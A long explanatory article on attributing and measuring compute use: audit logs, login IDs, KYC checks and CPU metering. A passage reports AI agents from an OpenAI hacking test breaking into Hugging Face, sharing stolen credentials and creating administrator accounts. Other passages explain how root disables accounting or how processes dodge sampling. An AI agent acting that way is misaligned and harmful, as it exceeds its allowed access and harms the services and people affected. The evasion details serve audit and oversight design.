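# Recording and tracing who used computing power: operating-system designs and legal audit

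## What it means to trace the use of computing power

Tracing the use of computing power means using records to establish who ran a workload on a computer and how much of the computer's capacity it used. A workload is a program or set of programs that someone runs for one purpose, such as simulating the weather or training a machine-learning model. Engineers and policy writers call the computer's capacity, and the processing done with it, compute. A usage record lists who ran a workload, what the workload was, when it ran and how much compute it used.

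Tracing who used computing power matters mostly on shared machines, such as university supercomputers and cloud data centres, where many people run workloads on hardware that belongs to someone else. Operators have kept usage records on such machines since the 1960s, mainly to work out what each user owed. Using a record as evidence of misuse is harder, because someone may then have a motive to falsify it. Some techniques for obtaining such evidence from records are in daily use, while others exist only as research prototypes or proposals.

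### Bitcoin on two public supercomputers

In March 2014 the inspector general of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds academic research, told Congress in the semiannual report *OIG SAR 50* (2014) that a researcher had used supercomputers at two universities to mine bitcoin. Mining creates new bitcoins through calculations designed to require a great deal of processing. According to the report, the researcher used over $150,000 of NSF-supported computer time to obtain bitcoins worth between $8,000 and $10,000.

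An undated *Closeout Memorandum* from the same office explains how the centres caught him. One weekend, staff at one centre noticed odd behaviour in his account, which he was authorised to use, including an open connection to a site outside the United States. They cut the connection and considered whether an intruder had taken over the account. When they contacted him, he said he had started the processes himself, for his research. The centre then found that the processes were mining bitcoin and warned the other NSF supercomputing centres, which began to check his recent activity. One found more mining, which he had started remotely from his home and office computers in another state. His own institution searched its machines and found mining of another currency, Litecoin. The office put the total at about 78 bitcoins and the cost at more than $152,000.

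The investigators had to determine who ran the work, what the work was, how much compute it used, and whether they could believe the evidence. They knew the account name from the start, but a thief with a stolen password would have appeared under the same name, so the staff first suspected an intruder. Both universities also noted that the researcher may have tried to hide what he was doing, in one case by reaching the supercomputer through a mirror site in Europe. He called the work research, and a bill for processor time looks the same whether the processor was simulating proteins or mining cryptocurrency. The office published a dollar estimate of the compute used but no figure for processor hours.

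The centres were easy to believe because they were the victims and had no evident reason to invent the mining. A centre would have been harder to believe if it had been selling him the time and had wanted to keep him as a customer. Each centre could examine only its own machines, and the second found the mining only after the first had raised the alarm.

The researcher was not prosecuted. In September 2014 the NSF Office of Inspector General's *OIG Semiannual Report* (2014) stated that the completed investigation had found too little evidence of criminal intent, and that the office had recommended that NSF bar him from federal funding for three years and recover the costs. The closing memorandum gives a slightly different reason for not prosecuting, which is insufficient evidence of unauthorised access. NSF eventually settled for a voluntary exclusion and community service. The researcher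 had permission to log in but used the access for an improper purpose, which even a perfect list of logins would not have revealed.

The case also helps to separate three aims of controlling misuse that people often confuse: prevention, detection and deterrence. Prevention stops the act before it happens, as when a system refuses to start a program or enforces a limit on processor time. Detection finds the act while it is going on or later. Deterrence leads people not to try because they think they would probably be caught and punished. A usage record does not prevent misuse by itself, but it directly helps staff detect it. The record deters people only if they know about it and somebody acts on what it contains. At the first centre, staff detected the mining early enough to stop it and prevent further loss. Deterrence failed with this researcher, but one failure does not show how many other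 people such records deter.

### Who keeps the record, and at which layer

At least three parties have an interest in a usage record: the customer who runs the workload, the provider that operates the machines, and the auditor who has a contractual or legal right to check the records. A customer who is doing something forbidden wants the record to show less compute or a more innocent kind of work. A provider that charges by the hour gains if the record shows more compute, but it may prefer to show less if a rule limits what it can sell or if the forbidden workload is its own. An auditor might also be biased. For example, an inspector from a rival state might exaggerate a breach or use the inspection to collect trade secrets. People within a party can also deceive it, as when a provider's system administrator secretly mines cryptocurrency at night.

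A record's origin within the system matters a good deal. The top layer is the program itself. The next is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls the hardware and every running program. Rented machines often have a hypervisor under the kernel, software that divides one physical machine among several virtual machines, each with its own kernel. A job scheduler works across many machines, queueing the jobs that users submit and assigning processors to them. Records can also come from the chip and the building around it.

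| Layer | What a record made there can contain | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Program | The task in its own terms, such as the steps of a training run | Whatever the program's author leaves out or misstates |
| Kernel | Which user started which program, and its processor time | The purpose of the program |
| Hypervisor | The size and running time of each virtual machine | The programs inside the virtual machine |
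| Job scheduler | Account, project, number of processors, start and end | What the job did with the processors |
| Chip | Counts of operations and of memory traffic | The person or account behind them |
| Building | Electricity, cooling and network traffic | Which customer caused them |

The records at the top of the table are the most informative, but also the easiest for a customer to falsify. Electricity meter readings are hard to falsify, but they contain no names. Each layer also depends on the ones below it. A kernel inside a virtual machine gets its clock and its processor from the hypervisor, so a provider that controls the hypervisor can distort what the kernel measures. In an ordinary cloud service, the customer, who may be the suspect, administers the kernel inside the virtual machine and can alter its logs, whereas a supercomputing centre normally controls the kernel its users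 run on.

Operators already collect records at all of these layers for billing, maintenance and security. Some systems combine layers. In AIX, a version of Unix, IBM's *Auditing subsystem* takes reports of security-relevant events from both the kernel and certain trusted programs. A logger inside the kernel then writes an entry with the event's name, the user responsible, the time and the outcome, followed by details specific to that event. The kernel can so supply the user and the time, while a trusted program supplies facts that only it has. But the administrator decides which events to log for which users, and can turn the whole subsystem off.

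### From billing to security audit

Usage records became a technical problem when several people began to use one computer at once. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Fernando Corbató, Robert Daley and Marjorie Merwin started designing the Compatible Time-Sharing System in the spring of 1961 and had a version to demonstrate that November, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Compatible Time-Sharing System (1961-1973)* (2011). When a machine runs one job at a time, a wall clock is nearly enough to price the job. It is no use with time-sharing, because the processor constantly switches between users. *Computer-usage accounting for generalized time-sharing systems*, an early article in *Communications of the ACM*, concluded that operators would have to measure each user's computer time and storage more exactly.

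Multics, the larger system that followed at MIT, was meant for selling computing as a utility. The memo *Resource Management and Accounting for Multics* treats the ability to charge for resources as necessary for this, and its outline includes the bookkeeping rule that the books must balance. Multics' *accounting overview* (1966) puts billing, auditing and the recording of history in a single layer, which also gave administrators procedures for changing account entries. This was convenient for billing, since somebody has to correct mistakes, but it would have been less suitable for an auditor who suspected the administrators.

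A Multics record could be very short. In *Process accounting*, a post to a mailing list about old computers, Anthony (2019) copied out the lines that a Multics system had printed when he logged off. They gave his user name, the date and time, 19 seconds of processor use, 2.4 units of memory use, and a cost of $1.33. He added that nobody was billing him, but the system collected the data anyway. The record shows who used the system, when and how much, but not what he was doing.

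Measurement of computing use had gaps from early on. CAL TSS, a time-sharing system at the University of California, Berkeley, accounted for central processor time in microseconds. But its designers had no way to assign the work of the peripheral processors, which handled input and output, to a particular user, so users were not charged for it.

Unix introduced a record for each process, or running instance of a program. In the Seventh Edition of Unix, the kernel added an entry to a file whenever a process ended. The UNIX Programmer's Manual's *acct(5)* lists the contents, which include a command name of up to ten characters, the time spent in the program's own code, the time the kernel spent on its behalf, and the total time elapsed. Each time is stored in 16 bits, 13 for the digits and 3 for a power of eight, so any count above 8,191 is rounded. This is precise enough for billing, but the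 entry has more serious faults as evidence. In the Berkeley version of Unix, Berkeley's *acct.5* (1985) explains, the command name is the first ten characters of the program's file name, so a user can disguise a mining program by renaming it "weather". A process that has not ended has no entry. Linux still offers this kind of accounting, and the Linux man-pages' *acct(5)* notes that details vary between systems.

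Security auditing developed separately, because the military wanted to put classified information on shared machines. The US Defense Department's computer security centre published its evaluation criteria, soon nicknamed the Orange Book, in August 1983, and the department adopted them as a standard in December 1985, according to the National Computer Security Center's *The Rainbow Books*. The standard, *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (Department of Defense, 1985), required systems to keep and protect audit information so that "actions affecting security can be traced to the responsible party". From class C2 upwards, a system had to identify each user individually and attach that identity to every action it audited. Each log entry had to record the date and time, the user, the type of event and whether it succeeded. Login entries also had to record where the login came from,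 such as the terminal. The system also had to log administrators' actions and protect the log from modification and unauthorised destruction.

The 1985 list has no field for the amount of computing. Billing files recorded quantities and often little else, while audit logs recorded actions without quantities. Tracing compute requires both, linked to the same person and workload, in records that can convince someone who does not trust the operator. The Orange Book partly met that last requirement by calling for security mechanisms that evaluators could examine independently, but evaluating a product does not verify what a particular operator did with it.

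*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), a widely read policy report, suggested that governments or others might monitor the inputs to AI to prevent its misuse, with computing hardware as the obvious candidate. It compared this to nuclear and chemical weapons agreements, under which inspectors monitor fissile material and chemical plants. It described a public or semi-public database of where the world's computing hardware is, which could also help enforce any later limits on how people use it. The report mostly asked whether such monitoring was feasible, whether video game consoles should count, and whether a public tally might encourage a wasteful race to own the most hardware.

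A register of that kind would show who owns the machines. It would not have helped in the bitcoin case, where everybody knew who owned the supercomputers. Brundage and colleagues came closer to tracing when they discussed AI services that customers use remotely. They asked how well a provider could tell whether a use was malicious, and how a cloud company could vet a customer's AI system if the system's inner workings were private.

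### Hashes, signatures and root privilege

Most schemes for making a usage record believable rely on two pieces of cryptography. Most of the problems with these schemes come from a privilege that every Unix-like system grants its administrator.

A cryptographic hash is a short, fixed-length value that a computer calculates from data of any length. Nobody can feasibly find two different inputs that produce the same hash. Suppose a usage record is a single digit, the number of hours a customer used. The common hash function SHA-256 turns "1" into a 64-character string beginning 6b86b273, and "2" into one beginning d4735e3a. An auditor who noted the first string last month can recalculate the hash today to check whether anyone has changed the 1 to a 2. This works only if a forger can't reach the auditor's copy, because someone who can change both the record and the hash can make them match.

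A digital signature ties data to the holder of a secret number, the private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. In a toy version of the RSA method, the public key is the pair 3 and 33, the private key is 7, and the hash of a record is 4. The provider signs by raising 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, then dividing by 33 and keeping the remainder, 16. The auditor raises 16 to the 3rd power, gets 4,096, divides by 33 and finds a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. If someone had altered the record so that its hash became 5, the check would fail. Anybody could work out the private key from numbers this small, but real RSA keys run to hundreds of digits. Even a sound signature proves only that someone with the key signed this exact record. If a provider signs a false number of hours, the signature is still valid.

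Root privilege is the authority of the administrator's account, which Unix calls "root" or the superuser. On a conventional system, root can read and change any file, stop any program and replace parts of the kernel. Root also controls process accounting. The *acct(2)* page of the UNIX Programmer's Manual describes a call that turns accounting on when given a file name and off when given a zero. The manual for OpenBSD, a present-day descendant of Unix, specifies that the call fails for anyone but the superuser. Someone with root privilege can turn accounting off at midnight, run a mining program until five, and then turn accounting back on, and the accounting file will have no entry for the program.

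Signing the file does not help much if the private key is on the same machine, because root can generally use the key too and sign the file again after deleting entries. The designer has to keep either the key or a copy of the record where the administrator cannot reach it. If the administrator works for the provider, that place has to be outside the provider's control.

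## Linking a workload to an accountable person

Even with an unaltered usage record, an auditor has to trace the name in it to somebody who can answer for the work. That name is usually a number that a computer assigned to an account, but courts and regulators deal with people and companies. To link the number to a person or company, the auditor has to go through several other records, kept by different parties for their own reasons, and match each one to the next.

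### From a registered company to a running process

Fenwick Forecasting Ltd, an invented firm, rents machines from a cloud provider to simulate the weather. The provider checks the firm's identity and opens an account for it. The firm gives one of its engineers, Ruth Kimber, a credential (proof of a right of access, such as a password or a private key). Kimber logs in to a rented virtual machine with her private key and starts the simulation in a container, which bundles a program with the files it needs and separates it from other programs on the same kernel. The kernel then runs the simulation as a process, and each of these steps leaves an identifier.

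| Step | Identifier in the example | Who stores it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Fenwick Forecasting Ltd, registration number 7700123 | Provider |
| Cloud account | 111122223333 | Provider |
| Virtual machine | vm-30c8, rented to that account from 09:00 to 17:00 | Provider |
| Credential | Fingerprint (hash) of Kimber's public key | Fenwick |
| Login | User `rkimber`, number 1004, session 57, from address 203.0.113.24 | Fenwick |
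| Container | 4f1c9a72e0b3 | Fenwick |
| Process | 24914, with `uid=0 auid=1004 ses=57` | Fenwick |

An auditor would normally start with the process number, which identifies a process only when combined with the machine and the time, because the kernel reuses process numbers. The auditor would then match user number 1004 to `rkimber` using the machine's list of accounts as it stood that day, since an administrator may later delete her account and give the number to someone else. The login log connects the session to a key, and Fenwick's own list connects the key to Kimber.

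The provider can use its own records to trace the machine to the firm. Only Fenwick, which administers the virtual machine's kernel, can trace the process to Kimber. If Fenwick is the suspect, the auditor may have to hold the firm responsible without knowing which employee did the work.

The process in the last row has two user numbers. Kimber switched to root before she started the container, so the ordinary number, `uid`, is 0, which always means root. If five engineers can all become root, a 0 does not show which of them started the process. Linux therefore keeps a second number, the audit login ID (`auid`). According to Red Hat's *Audit System Reference*, a user gets this number at login and the user's processes inherit it, even after the user switches to another account. Sun's version of Unix had the same feature earlier. Oracle's *SunSHIELD Basic Security Module Guide* says that administrators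 can "always trace actions back to the original user who had logged in". That claim is too strong, as explained below.

Linux sets the number with a small module from PAM, the libraries that programs use to check who is logging in. The manual page, Linux-PAM's *pam_loginuid*, reserves the module for programs through which people or jobs enter the system, such as the remote-login server. Administrators should not attach it to `su` or `sudo`, the commands for switching accounts, because it would then replace the original number with the new account's. The module can also refuse logins while the audit service is not running.

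Each login also gets a session number, the `ses` field. Steve Grubb, who wrote the module, explained on a Red Hat mailing list that new processes inherit this too, so an administrator can trace an action to one particular login. The auditor could separate what Kimber did in the morning from what a thief did with her key at night. Grubb's description of the session number as "untamperable" is fair for ordinary users but not for root.

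### Where the link breaks

Inheritance can also attach the login ID to the wrong person. In the same Red Hat mailing list discussion, an administrator described logging in, switching to a privileged account and starting an application that left background processes, called daemons, running to wait for requests. When a second user asked the application to open files, a daemon opened them, and every audit entry carried the first user's login ID. The advice was to have systemd, which starts services on most Linux machines, start the daemons instead. They would then belong to no user's session and have a login ID of -1.

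Recording no name is better than recording the wrong one, but somebody still has to find out who made the request. Linux uses -1 for a login ID that has not been set. Because it stores the ID as an unsigned 32-bit number, the log shows 2³² - 1, or 4294967295. Red Hat's *What does "auid=4294967295" mean in the RHEL audit log?* includes a real entry from cron, the program that starts jobs at set times. Cron obtained credentials for root at 06:10:01 UTC on 1 January 2016, and the entry has `uid=0` with 4294967295 for both the login ID and the session.

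Cron is on Linux-PAM's list of programs that should set a login ID, but the module sets the ID only when a session opens, just after cron obtains credentials. The job itself would normally get the ID of the account that owns the schedule, which causes a different problem. If Kimber becomes root and adds a mining program to root's schedule for 3 a.m., the program will run with root's login ID, not hers. To find her, the auditor needs a log entry from the previous day showing who edited the schedule.

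Jobs on a cluster have a similar gap. Suppose Kimber submits her simulation to a job scheduler, which runs it on forty machines that she never logs in to. A daemon on each machine starts the process, and unless the operator has configured the daemon to set a login ID, the kernel's entry will look like this:

`pid=31207 uid=1004 auid=4294967295 ses=4294967295`

The process keeps her ordinary user number because the daemon switched to her account before starting the program. The scheduler's database connects the process to job 88213, the job to `rkimber`, and the time of submission to a login on another machine. The process can still be traced to her, but doing so now depends on the scheduler's records.

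Whether a container keeps the user's login ID depends on how it starts. Podman, a common container program, normally starts a container as a descendant of the user's own session, so the ID carries over. With Docker, a daemon starts the container at the user's request, so the container inherits its login ID from the daemon. Logging in inside a container may not set a new ID. According to the Linux-PAM manual, when the login happens inside a user namespace (a Linux feature that gives a container its own set of user numbers) and the kernel does not allow the login ID to be overwritten, the module returns a code that means "ignore", and the login can go ahead without a new ID.

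Shared service accounts break the link to a person at an earlier stage. Many organisations give a group of programs one password for a common service because a single password is easy to manage. In its technical report on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, OpenAI wrote that many of its research workloads used the same credential for Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. A log of account names on that service could not have distinguished these workloads from one another. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new research workloads in early July.

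A reseller also makes it harder to link workloads to accountable people, but on a larger scale. If a reseller rents a thousand processors and sublets them to thirty customers, the provider's records name only the reseller, and only the reseller knows who the customers are. An auditor then needs the reseller to have kept good records, perhaps in a country where the auditor has no right to see them.

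If someone uses a stolen credential, the chain will lead to the wrong person even when every record is present and correct. If someone copies and uses Kimber's key, the machine will log `rkimber` and session 58, and the auditor will trace the workload to her. To determine whether she ran it, the auditor needs evidence from outside the chain, such as the address the login came from or, as in the bitcoin case, the account owner's answer when asked.

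### What a know-your-customer check establishes

The top row of the table depends on a know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which a provider verifies who a customer is and who owns it. Banks use these checks to stop money laundering. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) worked out how the US government could apply them to companies that rent out computing for AI, an idea Microsoft had already raised. They noted that US cloud providers were not then required to verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced AI chips.

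Under this scheme, a provider would first collect the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, directors and tax number. It would then identify the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company, and record each one's full name, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and identity-document number. The provider would check all this against government registries, ask what the computing was for and, where relevant, look into anyone the customer was subletting it to. Afterwards it would watch for changes in use and keep records of whom it had supplied or refused.

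Egan and Heim took their definition of a beneficial owner from US financial rules. It covers anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or who owns or controls at least 25 percent of it. Five partners with 20 percent each would all fall below the ownership threshold, so the provider would have to find out which of them ran the firm.

A completed check establishes that a company exists, that its papers name certain owners, and that somebody presented those papers on a certain date. It does not establish who at the company logs in or whether the stated purpose is true, which Egan and Heim admitted is difficult to verify. Training an AI model and running a finished one both take a great deal of computing, and providers promise customers not to look at their code or data. Some sell services designed to make looking technically impossible. Egan and Heim suggested starting from what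 the provider already knows, such as the number of chip-hours and how the customer wants the chips connected.

Shell companies are the obvious way to defeat the check, because their papers can be genuine while the real owner stays hidden. Egan and Heim hoped this would become harder under a US rule, due in January 2024, that required companies to report their owners to the government. In March 2025 the Treasury dropped that requirement for companies formed in the United States, so a provider can no longer count on it when the shell company is domestic.

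The quality of a check also depends on whether the provider wants to do it well. Egan and Heim pointed out that regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements of the US Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. A cloud company about to close a large sale has much the same reason as those banks had to accept inadequate paperwork.

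The full check would apply only to very large customers. Egan and Heim proposed setting the threshold at about the total FLOP (arithmetic operations) used to train GPT-4, which by one estimate cost $50 million to train. The provider would set warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, and would cut off any customer who reached it without passing the check. They expected few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less computing or far more. Orders of that size usually involve thousands of chips and a negotiation with the sales team, so the provider already knows about them.

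A $50 million threshold would not have caught the bitcoin researcher, whose $150,000 of computer time was about 0.3 percent of that amount. A know-your-customer (KYC) check would have added little anyway, since the centres already knew his name. Splitting a project among several providers would also keep each part under the threshold, unless the providers compared their customers' totals. For smaller customers, Egan and Heim suggested a lighter identity check, which could build on a 2021 executive order about cloud accounts.

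### When an agent starts the work

All of this assumes that a person decides to run the workload. An AI agent is a program that uses an AI model to choose its own next steps, and it can start processes, call outside services or rent more machines without anyone approving each action. Suppose Kimber asks an agent to improve the forecast, and overnight it rents two hundred more machines with Fenwick's key. The account leads to Fenwick and the credential to Kimber, but nothing in the chain shows which commands she typed and which the agent chose.

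An agent cannot pay a fine or appear in court, so the accountable party must be a person or an organisation. The candidates include Kimber, Fenwick, the firm that sold the agent and the company that trained the model. In a footnote, Egan and Heim imagined an AI system that behaves like a computer worm and acquires computing for itself. They wanted providers to make sure that whoever obtains access is a legitimate legal entity. This keeps a company's name at the top of the chain, which seems right as a default, because Fenwick chose to give the agent its key and can revoke it. But the agent also needs its own identifier. Kimber's responsibility may depend on whether she asked for more machines or the agent rented them unprompted, and the auditor cannot tell which happened from a log that doesn't separate her actions from the agent's.

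Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, argue that a process is the wrong unit for linking a workload to an accountable person. A process identifies the running program and the resources it uses, but not who delegated the task or what limits they set. An agent may also outlast its processes, since the system can restart it or move it to another machine partway through a task. They propose a software layer above the kernel that gives each agent a lasting identifier and a set of permissions limited in scope and time. When an agent requests an action with outside effects, this layer checks the request and records the decision and the reason for it in an append-only log. The design is only a proposal, but it is intended to run on top of existing Linux and Windows features.

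Passing an identifier from an agent to the processes it starts is fairly easy on a single machine. The simplest way is an environment variable, a named piece of text that each new process copies from its parent, but any process can change its own copy. The login ID is more reliable. If an operator creates a separate user account for each agent run and starts the agent through a program that sets the login ID, the kernel will attach that ID to everything the agent starts directly. The operator then keeps a table showing, for instance, that user 5012 was run 31 of the forecasting agent, started by Kimber at 18:40. Work that the agent asks a daemon to do will lose the ID, as it would if a person made the request.

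Inheritance works only within one machine, so the agent needs a credential to present to other services. One solution is a signed token that names both Kimber and run 31, lists what the agent may do, and expires after an hour. A service that receives the token checks the signature and logs both names. If the agent hands part of the task to a second agent, the issuer makes a token with fewer permissions that adds the second agent's name. A token works for whoever holds it, so if run 31 gives its token to run 32, the logs will attribute run 32's work to run 31.

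### Tracing the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents shared credentials with one another, and two companies had to work out where an attack had come from. On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. The company used a log of more than 17,000 actions to reconstruct what the attacker did and which credentials it touched. It did not know which AI model the agents ran on, or even whether it was a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or one that anyone can download.

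Some of these records came from outside the company. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents had taken over a code-testing environment belonging to a customer of another infrastructure company and used it as a base. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that environment and compared them with its own platform logs.

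Anyone who relied on account names to trace the attack would have identified the wrong people. According to OpenAI's technical report, one agent found fourteen Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them where other agents could pick them up. The agents also stored files in an account at another company, using a credential that its owner had exposed. Identity checks on these accounts would have identified only people who had left their credentials exposed. The owner of the environment that served as a base also had nothing to do with the attack.

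OpenAI held the missing records but did not yet know it. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, OpenAI's security monitoring flagged unusual activity linked to an internal test of its models' hacking ability. At first nobody had reason to connect this with Hugging Face. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files from the storage account and warned the company, which replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's package store.

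The match was convincing because two companies had separately collected evidence containing the same credentials, the same storage account and OpenAI's own server. No single item would have been enough to identify the source, since an attacker can plant a network name to incriminate someone else, and two attackers could have found the same exposed account. OpenAI also had strong reasons to hope for a different answer, yet it publicly identified its models as the source on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026).

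Identifying the source therefore took eleven days from the first action in Hugging Face's reconstruction, seven from the last, and four from the public disclosure. This is quick, but it depended on OpenAI noticing something odd in its own systems and then getting in touch. Hugging Face had a detailed record of what happened but could not name the source in its disclosure. Schneier expected that there would have been an international crisis if the model had belonged to a Chinese company. Hugging Face might then have had to make its case without the company's logs.

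A KYC check on OpenAI would not have shortened the search. According to Hugging Face's timeline, the test ran on OpenAI's own infrastructure, so no outside provider was renting machines to a stranger. Egan and Heim had suggested that large technology companies might keep similar records of their internal use, but left the details to further research.

OpenAI's records were good enough to distinguish the work of its different models. The technical report attributes most of the attack to a research model that the company never intended to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which it sells. For example, one GPT-5.6 agent read ten protected rows of a dataset using a credential that other agents had shared. Agents had also created administrator accounts on the package store, and responders removed 22 of them. An auditor with only the list of accounts could not have matched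 those 22 to any employees.

Outsiders could examine the agents' behaviour only with OpenAI's cooperation. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked on the company's premises for a total of six days. Wijk and Cotra came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI could redact their report, but they stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted otherwise.

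Knowing which company's agents carried out the attack did not settle who should be held legally responsible. Schneier asked why the United States was not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. He compared the case to the Morris worm, a self-spreading program from 1988 that he also described as an experiment that got out. One of his readers replied that prosecutors had been able to prove intent in Morris's case, but that this one looked more like recklessness. A record of which agent ran which command does little to distinguish intent from recklessness, because prosecutors would need to know what the people who started the test had expected the agents to do.

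## Measuring how much compute was used

After tracing a workload to Fenwick Forecasting, the invented firm in the previous section, an auditor must still measure how much computing the workload took. On an ordinary processor (CPU), the usual measure is processor time, the number of seconds the processor spent running the program. Kernels have measured this for decades, and engineers understand the errors well. Measurement is harder on GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. The most common GPU reading is a percentage that is easy to mistake for the amount of arithmetic done.

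### Sampling the processor

A CPU switches between processes many times a second, and sampling is the way to measure each one's share of CPU time with the least overhead. A timer interrupts the processor at a fixed rate, which for many years was 100 times a second. At each interrupt, the kernel checks which process is running and attributes the whole interval since the last interrupt to it. This interval is called a tick, and at that rate it lasts 10 milliseconds. If one process runs for the first 9 milliseconds of a tick and another runs for the last one, the kernel attributes all 10 to the second process.

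These errors tend to cancel out, because a process that uses 30 percent of the processor should be running at about 30 percent of the interrupts. Etsion, Tsafrir and Feitelson (2003), in *Effects of Clock Resolution on the Scheduling of Interactive and Soft Real-Time*, tested this on a 664 MHz Pentium III running Linux. They logged every switch between processes using the processor's cycle counter, which advances with each cycle of the chip's clock, and compared the true running times with those the kernel had charged.

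| Program | Time charged at 100 interrupts a second, as a share of true time | The same at 1,000 a second |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous calculation | 100.7% | 100.4% |
| Quake 3 (a game) | 103.1% | 103.4% |
| Emacs (a text editor) | 107.5% | 94.7% |
| Xine (a video player) | 127.5% | 102.5% |
| Display server, while Xine was playing | 2.0% | 93.2% |

The kernel recorded no processor time for 96 percent of Emacs's turns on the processor, but it recorded too much for the rest, which brought the total within 8 percent of actual use. The display server, which draws the screen, used about 20 percent of the processor, but the kernel recorded almost none of it. This happened because Xine woke up at a tick and passed a new frame to the display server, which then worked for 0.8 or 0.9 of a tick and finished just before the next interrupt.

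In 1999, an engineer named Lespinasse was writing a video program that handled 25 frames a second on a machine with 100 interrupts a second. Linux sometimes reported the program's processor use as 0 percent and sometimes as 25. *CPU load*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes a worse hypothetical case, in which the kernel reports no load on a machine that is busy nearly 99 percent of the time.

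Sampling is accurate to about 1 percent for programs that calculate continuously, such as a long simulation or a mining program, if nobody interferes. The difficulty for an auditor is that a dishonest customer could deliberately try to cause what happened to the display server by accident.

### Timestamps at every switch

Instead of sampling, the kernel can read the cycle counter when a process starts running and again when it stops. If a process starts at 3.2 milliseconds and stops at 11.9, the kernel records 8.7 milliseconds of use, however many interrupts came in between. A program can't lower its total by avoiding the interrupts, because the kernel no longer uses them to calculate it. *A Modular and Fault-Tolerant Data Transport Framework*, which traced strange processor readings to 10-millisecond sampling, used a kernel patch of this kind for all its later measurements.

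Linux has an option to read the counter whenever a process enters or leaves the kernel. The help text for this option, *CONFIG_VIRT_CPU_ACCOUNTING*, warns that it slows the system slightly and advises anyone in doubt to leave it off. The usual method, found in *cputime.c* in Debian's source for Linux 6.19.8, combines an exact total with an estimated split. The scheduler keeps an exact running time for each process, and the kernel uses tick samples only to divide that time between the program's own code and the work the kernel did for it. An auditor can therefore trust the total more than the split. For example, if a process ran for exactly 10 seconds, with 300 samples in its own code and 100 in the kernel, Linux would report 7.5 seconds and 2.5 seconds.

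Even with an exact clock, the kernel can charge time to the wrong process. When a network packet arrives, the kernel interrupts the running process to handle it, and may charge that process for the time even if the packet was for another one. Linux can count interrupt time separately, but earlier code could miss it entirely on firewalls and similar machines, where a processor may go for a while without a timer tick. In *sched/cputime*, van Riel replaced that code.

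Liu and Ding (2010), in *On Trustworthiness of CPU Usage Metering and Accounting*, asked how easily a provider could overcharge a customer. They called a meter trustworthy if it showed the same processor time as the job would take on an identical machine owned by the customer. They assumed that the provider could not alter the kernel or the customer's program. On a desktop computer running Linux, they still inflated the measured time of their test programs in several ways, most of them simple. One method added about 34 seconds to the measured time of each of four programs.

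Only one of Liu and Ding's methods exploited the gap between ticks. The others caused extra work to run inside the customer's process, or on its behalf, so a perfect clock would have counted that time too. Liu and Ding therefore wanted source integrity and execution integrity in addition to fine-grained metering. Source integrity means that only the expected code runs in the customer's process, and execution integrity means that nobody has diverted that code from its proper course. They considered execution integrity an open problem for general software. They did not test ways of lowering the measured usage, which would matter more under a legal limit.

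### Control groups and virtual machines

Fenwick's simulation may start thousands of processes, but the auditor wants one total. Linux can produce that total using a control group, or cgroup, a set of processes that the kernel measures and limits together. Container programs normally create a cgroup for each container, and any process started inside the container joins its cgroup. An administrator can read a cgroup's counter at any time, whereas the old Unix accounting file had no entry for a process until it ended.

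According to Hyper's *Sys.Linux.Cgroup.V2.CpuStat*, the manual for software that uses this counter for billing, the counter advances only while one of the group's processes is running on a processor. A single reading means little, so the software subtracts one reading from another to measure use over a period. If the counter for Kimber's container stood at 1,200,000,000 microseconds at 09:00 and 116,400,000,000 at 17:00, the container used 115,200 seconds, or 32 hours, of processor time. That is equivalent to four processors working continuously for the eight hours. The operator has to save the last reading before deleting the container, because the counter disappears with it.

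The list of figures the kernel reports can change too. In July 2026, Cui proposed in *cgroup/cpu* to correct the official documentation, which still listed three processor-time figures although the kernel always printed four and sometimes a fifth. An audit standard that relies on these figures would have to name the kernel version.

A virtual machine complicates the measurement because its kernel does not control the real processor. The hypervisor can pause the machine to run another customer's, and the kernel inside cannot directly detect the pause. If the pause takes up 4 milliseconds of a 10-millisecond tick, the process ran for only 6 milliseconds. Linux calls the other 4 "steal time" and, where the hypervisor reports it, subtracts it before adding the tick to the process's total. Measurements based on timestamps need a similar correction because the clock keeps running during the pause.

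The provider could falsify the steal time, since its hypervisor supplies the figure. But the hypervisor also times each virtual processor for its own purposes, which gives the auditor a second figure. If Fenwick's kernel reports 32 hours of processor time and the provider's hypervisor recorded only 25 for the same machine, at least one of the figures is wrong.

Even a correct number of seconds does not show how much work the processor did, because a program that waits an hour for data from memory is recorded as using the same time as one that does arithmetic for an hour. Hardware performance counters help measure that work. They are registers in the chip that count events such as instructions, memory accesses and floating-point operations. Engineers built them for finding faults and speeding up programs, so on AI chips users can control and reset them. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying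 Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that a meter used for enforcement could not let users do this.

### What a busy GPU is doing

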